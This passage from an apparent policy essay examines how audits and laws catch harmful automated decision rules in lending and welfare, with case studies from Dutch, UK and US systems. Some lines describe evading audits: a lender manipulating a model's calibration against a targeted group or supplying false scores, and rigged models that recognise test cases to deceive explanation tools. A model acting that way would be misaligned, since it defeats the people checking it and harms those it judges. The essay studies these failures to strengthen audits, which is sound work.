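Checking calibration reveals the change, because the model is right about the targeted applicants more often than its confidence implies. In the credit experiment, the average calibration error rose from about 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, and it was about 11 points at the confidence level where the targeted applicants ended up.

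A lender could defeat a simple calibration check by giving the auditor false scores or a different model. Rabanser and colleagues prevent this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The check works as follows:

1. The lender commits to one model, in a way that prevents it from switching later.
2. The auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes.
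3. The lender runs the model on them and proves that each score came from that model.
4. The protocol sorts the cases by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy at each level.
5. The auditor learns only whether every gap is within a publicly agreed limit.

The lender can therefore keep its model secret. The auditor also has to confirm that the model used on customers is the one the lender committed to.

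The check works only if the reference cases include enough people from the targeted group, and the auditor may not be able to identify those people in advance. Detection became less reliable as the researchers removed them from the reference data. Models are often miscalibrated by accident, so a failed check does not prove bad intent and the auditor would have to investigate further.

Computing time is another obstacle. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the small credit model but an estimated 333 seconds for a large image network. At those rates, 5,000 cases would take about 35 minutes for the credit model and 19 days for the image network.

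The check would also miss a lender that deliberately avoids collecting the records that would help it assess a group. Its model's uncertainty about those applicants can be real and perfectly calibrated, so the lender would pass the check while they waited in the same queue. A regulator could find this more easily by comparing how often each group goes to review, how long its members wait and how many withdraw.

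### Field trials that could settle the dispute

An agency can test these claims on real cases. The trial in Northampton County lasted 14 months, and *Better Together?* describes one of similar size, with 4,681 families. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) instead used an administrative accident in a large US county, where software could display a risk score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. They had about 130,000 observations. All three studies compare decisions made with and without a score, but none tests a system that abstains on only some cases.

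A trial in the benefits office could take the claims on which the system would abstain and randomly assign each claimant to one of four conditions:

- the caseworker receives the claim with no mention of the system;
- the caseworker learns that the system has abstained;
- the caseworker sees the prediction with a warning;
- the caseworker sees the prediction alone.

Comparing the first two would show whether abstention itself changes people's judgement, as it seemed to among the clinicians. Comparing the second and third would show whether withholding or friction works better. The office should also pass a random sample of claims with confident predictions to caseworkers under the first condition, to find out whether they catch errors that the threshold lets through.

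The trial needs a measure of success that does not depend on the caseworkers' own decisions. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) discusses this as the selective-labels problem, in which outcomes are often visible only for the cases that people selected. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The benefits office has less of this problem, because investigators can check refused claims as well as paid ones.

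Suppose caseworkers are wrong on 5 per cent of deferred claims when they work alone, and the office wants to know whether a deferral notice raises this to 8 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, the office would need about 1,060 claims in each condition, or about 4,200 in all. Both child-welfare trials included slightly more than that. The office would need more claims if decisions by the same caseworker tended to be similar, and about ten times as many to detect the same difference within a group that makes up a tenth of claimants.

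The office should also record how long each claimant waits and how many give up before a decision. Someone who abandons a valid claim after two months in the queue does not appear in any count of wrong decisions.

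## Whether audits catch harmful rules, and what the law requires

An audit protects people only if it finds the harmful rule and the institution then changes or drops the system. Critics of abstention can point to several welfare systems where audits found discrimination that a confidence threshold would not have revealed. But most of those audits came after years of use, too late to protect the people the systems had already singled out.

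### Nationality in Dutch childcare benefits

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a model that scored childcare benefit applications by risk, and staff checked the applications with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority, a regulator that can demand internal records, reported in July 2020 that the model had scored applications partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch national. It found this unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros.

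Anyone who listed the model's features and asked what justified each one would have noticed nationality immediately, but the finding came seven years after the model was introduced. Wang and colleagues describe parents who owed hundreds of thousands of euros and had no way to correct the data behind their debts. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

It is hard to say how much harm an earlier audit would have prevented. Lighthouse Reports, which has investigated welfare algorithms in five European countries, notes that the extent of the model's role is still unclear. The tax authority also followed an all-or-nothing rule that could make parents repay a whole year's benefit because of a small mistake. People wrote that rule, and it would have hurt the parents the model selected whether or not the model used nationality as a feature.

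### Rotterdam's fraud scores

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The city investigated about the top 1,000 each year. Some only had to send in documents, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes.

The city's own audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, criticised its use of algorithms in an April 2021 report, *gekleurde technologie*. The report gave fluency in Dutch as an example of a feature that could lead to unwanted discrimination. The office also found that the city kept poor records of how it had vetted its features, according to a government answer to the Dutch lower house. The city suspended the model a few months later and said its internal assessments had found bias it could not remove.

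Outsiders learned how the model worked only after that. Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years requesting material and received the code, the list of 315 features and the model itself. The city refused to release the training data but sent charts of it, and the reporters found the real records in the charts' source code.

To isolate the effect of a feature, the reporters made two copies of the records that differed only in that feature and ran both through the model. The model flagged nearly 2.22 times as many people when everyone's Dutch was recorded as poor as when it was recorded as good. About 20 features measured language in some way, so deleting one would have left many others with similar information.

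Age had the largest effect, and younger people received higher scores. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. A system that abstained on unfamiliar cases might have withheld the scores of many young people. It would have been less likely to withhold the scores of people with poor Dutch, because they were presumably common in the records.

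The model was also weak. The city's evaluation found it only 50 per cent more accurate than picking people at random. About 21 per cent of recipients in a random sample had broken a rule, deliberately or not. On that basis, only about 32 per cent of the people the model picked for investigation would have broken one.

Rotterdam's developers had written a basic audit program to check whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that nobody had used it. No one had the job of running the program and acting on the result.

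The reporters did not receive the outcomes of past investigations, so they could show that the model flagged people with poor Dutch more often, but not whether it was wrong about them more often.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its Smart Check model before relying on it. The model was meant to select welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers had been doing. According to an account published by the Pulitzer Center, the city consulted experts, ran bias tests and asked for feedback from people the system would affect. It chose a readable additive model with 15 features, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnic background.

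The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later obtained counts of correct and incorrect flags for each group. These are the results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
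| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests the opposite. When groups differ in how many people deserve investigation, a model generally cannot equalise all of these measures. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

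It then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to others, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion. The gap in wrongful flags between nationality groups nearly disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

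The city tried the adjusted model on all incoming applications in the summer of 2023, now with real consequences for applicants. The bias was now in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. The model also led to more investigations but was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The city shelved it in November.

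One cause of the excess investigations was that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of recipients. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases and 7 per cent of real applications deserve investigation, and that the two sets are otherwise alike. The true odds for an application are then

true odds = model's odds × (0.07 / 0.93).

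Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56. A score of 0.56 would correspond to a true chance of about 9 per cent, and a score of 0.95 to only 59 per cent. A confidence threshold would have treated an application scoring 0.95 as one of the safest to decide automatically. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the new bias harder to explain.

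This is the best result for auditing among the welfare systems described here, because the city stopped after a pilot rather than after four years. It is weaker evidence for feature audits, because the model was readable and had few features, yet the fault emerged only when investigators checked its effect on new applicants.

### Hiring tools in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results.

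The auditor compares outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For each group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group.

If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.9. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The law also does not require the auditor to compare results across age groups or between disabled and non-disabled candidates.

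The auditor is also not required to examine the tool's features or check whether its scores predict good work. A video-interview tool that gives candidates higher scores for having a bookshelf behind them would have a ratio near 1 if every group had bookshelves equally often. The rule would still be arbitrary, and the tool could apply it with complete confidence.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.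 The city has hardly tried thorough audits of hiring tools, so this record is little evidence of whether they would work.

### Universal Credit advances in the UK

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) lends new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, an advance on their first payment. Since 2021, a model has scored requests for these advances and referred the riskiest to staff.

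The public first saw an audit of the Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP) AI fraud detection system through a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal analysis that found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. After criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the department agreed to publish such analyses, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department also went to court to keep some details of the model secret.

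The published assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers the year to March 2025. The first two columns of figures below come from it, and the third is their product. A figure of 1 means the two groups had equal rates.

| Group, and who it is compared with | Requests referred | Referrals that staff refused | Refusals after referral, per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals, with UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
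| Aged 55 to 65, with 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Couples, with single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| People reporting an illness, with others | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The department treats it as a good sign when the first two figures are both above 1 or both below 1. It was therefore satisfied with the results for couples and people reporting an illness, but promised to retrain the model because of the results for nationality and some age groups.

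A poor result can pass this test. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 1,000 requests from single people and staff refuse half of them. The other 50 requests are legitimate, so those people go through a needless check before getting their money. By the ratios in the table, the model would refer 83 of every 1,000 requests from couples, and staff would refuse only 10. The other 73 would be legitimate, so couples would face more needless checks than single people even though far fewer of their requests were fraudulent.

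Staff refused about the same share of referrals from UK and non-UK nationals. The assessment counts a request as fraudulent when staff refuse it, so any wrongful refusals count as the model's successes. The similar rates could therefore mean that the model was targeting fraud accurately, or that staff wrongly refused some people, for example because their foreign documents were unfamiliar.

The department has some good safeguards. Staff do not see the risk score or know that a referral came from the model, which should limit automation bias. They also receive a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, so the department can look for fraud the model misses. A referred request that staff approve typically takes one day longer than one that nobody checks. That is a much smaller burden than a home visit in Rotterdam, though a day can matter to someone who needs an advance to buy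 food.

The assessment could not test for race or disability, because too few of the people referred had answered the optional equality questions. Age was the only legally protected characteristic it measured.

The model's benefits are modest too. In the letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, the department's most senior official says that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years (Schofield, 2025). Staff refused about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged.

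The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, reports in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that officials showed it classified information about the system, partly on a site visit. This satisfied the IMA that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor, and it closed the case. Its conclusion and the referral figures can both be accurate, since other features can act as stand-ins for nationality. Outsiders cannot check this because the IMA is not allowed to publish what it saw.

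In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it did not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. The reply is consistent with the published assessment only if a staff review of a risky advance does not count as a fraud investigation.

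The following month, the department was testing another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Staff will make all the decisions, but the model will influence whose claims are reviewed. The department could publish the test results for each group before it expands the system, instead of four years afterwards.

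Members of Parliament have trouble finding out which systems exist. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* reports that the government's public register held only 125 records, and 11 mentioned fraud in February 2026.

### When auditors can only query a model

Many outside auditors cannot get the model file or the training data. They can only submit cases and see the scores. They can find a strong, simple effect this way, such as a lower score for everyone in a new job, but they can miss a rule that applies to fewer cases.

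Suppose the housing model penalises new jobs only when the claimant also lives alone and has recently moved, which is true of one claim in 200. An auditor who submits 300 randomly chosen claims has a 22 per cent chance of including none of the affected people:

(1 − 1/200)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22.

Even if the sample includes one such claim, the auditor has to notice that its score is odd and work out which combination caused it. An institution could also recognise the test cases and treat them differently, as rigged models did to deceive popular explanation tools.

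More queries would help with both rarity and combinations. They would not reveal that inspectors recorded missed appointments as invalid claims, because that fact is in the office's procedures and not in the model's answers. Each kind of access leaves something hidden:

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can test | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether changing a feature changes the score | What the recorded labels mean |
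| The model and its input data, as in Rotterdam | The effect of any feature on real people's scores | Error rates, if the outcomes are missing |
| Counts of right and wrong flags, as in Amsterdam | Error rates for the groups counted | Errors in groups nobody counted |
| A supervised viewing, as in the UK | Whatever officials agree to show | The evidence, from everyone else |

Amsterdam's arrangement is a promising compromise when records are confidential. The reporters wrote the tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for each group. The reporters had to trust the city's numbers, even though the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. An independent body with access to the records could run the tests instead. To catch the housing rule, it would also need to interview inspectors and recheck some claims from scratch.

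### A legal duty to involve a person

Laws can require human involvement in a decision, an explanation for the people it affects, or testing and documentation of the decision rule. These requirements have an advantage over a confidence threshold because they apply however confident the system is.

Article 22 of the GDPR permits solely automated decisions with significant effects only when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. If an office in the EU automatically refused the man who had just started work, the article would still apply even though the model's confidence was 0.97.

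An institution might try to avoid the legal limits on automated decisions by having a clerk approve every result. The SCHUFA judgment makes this harder, because a decisive score already counts as a decision. The law is less clear when a score only determines whom officials investigate. In Rotterdam, an investigator gathered evidence before anyone lost benefits, so a court would have to decide whether the investigation itself affected people significantly enough for the limits to apply.

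The UK has relaxed its version of the article. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can fully automate most decisions that have significant effects on people. They must tell the people affected and let them give their views, have a person intervene and contest the decision. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and a clerk's routine approval should not count as such involvement.

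These safeguards would apply to the man's case, but only after he had been refused and only if he used them. Most people in Robodebt's pilots never contacted the department. The reviewer must also be free to ask why the man missed the inspection, not just confirm that he did. Sargeant and colleagues warn that laws that rely on human involvement may be inadequate if reviewers lack the time, training or information to question the system.

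### A legal duty to give reasons

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result could be enough, but sending her a complex formula would not. If the agency claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs her interest in the explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

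For the man in the housing example, such an explanation might be that the system would have paid his claim if he had been in his job for a year. He would then know which feature to dispute. An advice centre that saw the same explanation in twenty letters could suspect a faulty rule, which no single claimant could easily do.

US lenders have had a similar duty for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific principal reasons on request, and many lenders include them in the refusal. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. But the official commentary allows a lender to name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant, so someone rejected for having a new job might be told only "length of employment".

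California will grant similar rights from 1 January 2027. Businesses that use automated technology in place of human decisions on matters such as housing, jobs and healthcare will have to notify people and, on request, explain how the technology was used to reach a decision about them.

Reasons are most useful to people who know that something has gone wrong. The housing claimant who is refused gets a letter, but an asthmatic whom a hospital sends home as low-risk has no refusal to appeal, and neither does a sick patient whom a cost-prediction algorithm never selects for extra help. A duty to give reasons will seldom expose a rule whose harmful decisions seem favourable to the people affected or go unnoticed by them.

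### A legal duty to test and document the rule

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring model justification by law. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or determine eligibility for essential public benefits. Providers of these systems must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

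One requirement directly relevant to the housing rule is that providers must state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. A developer who had to write "a failed check means an invalid claim" would have a reason to ask an inspector whether that was true. The duty applies to the whole system before anyone uses it, so it could protect claimants who would never appeal and patients who receive a harmful "low-risk" label.

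The Act also has serious gaps. Most providers of the systems on this list assess their own compliance, so an outside expert may never challenge the assumption. The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only executes rules written by people, which would exclude a scheme like Robodebt. *Algoritmes getoetst*, a study of nine Dutch government algorithms by the national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer), deliberately includes simple ones because they can affect people as much as complex ones do.

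The high-risk duties are not yet in force, so nobody can judge them by their results. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

In the UK, public bodies must already consider how their policies affect people with protected characteristics. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The ruling gives claimants a way to challenge an untested system, however confident its predictions are. But the duty covers only public bodies, and it may not help people in new jobs, who are not a protected group.

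US rules are narrower and vary by state. A lender that uses age in a credit score must have a statistically sound scoring system and revalidate it periodically. Validation tests whether the score predicts repayment, so a harmful rule that predicts well would pass. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use postcodes as a stand-in for race and other protected characteristics. California will require risk assessments for many automated decisions. New York City's audit law achieves little because the audits cover only selection rates and enforcement is weak.

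Of the three kinds of duty, testing has the best chance of stopping a confident harmful rule before it hurts anyone. Reviewers who can overturn decisions and letters that explain them are still valuable, because a developer's assumptions can be wrong in ways that only a claimant would notice.

### What evidence would show that audits prevent harm

A list of faults that auditors have found does not show how many they missed. One way to measure this is to plant faults. The benefits office could train ten versions of its model on records containing harmful practices, with a different practice for each version, such as counting missed appointments as fraud. It could train ten more on corrected records. Auditors would examine all twenty without knowing which were which. If they found all ten faults, the office could be 95 per cent confident that they would find at least 74 per cent of faults of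 that kind. The corrected versions would show how often they raised false alarms. Letting some auditors only query the model, and giving others the records and access to staff, would show how much each kind of access helps.

A planted fault is easier to study than an institution's response to a real one. Rotterdam changed its selection of features four times before it suspended the model, and the UK department kept its model running while it planned to retrain it. A government that cannot audit all forty of its systems at once could draw lots to choose which twenty to audit first. Investigators would then recheck random decisions from all forty against evidence of what people were entitled to. If the audited systems made fewer wrongful refusals than the others, that would be good evidence that auditing had prevented harm. If auditors had reported many faults but wrongful refusals were equally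 frequent in both groups, the institutions were probably not acting on the reports.

Investigators should also check the process that an audited system replaces. Amsterdam's Smart Check model completely replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications. Keeping a random tenth of applications in the old process would have preserved the comparison. The comparison matters because shelving Smart Check returned applicants to caseworkers, who had wrongly investigated women more often than men.
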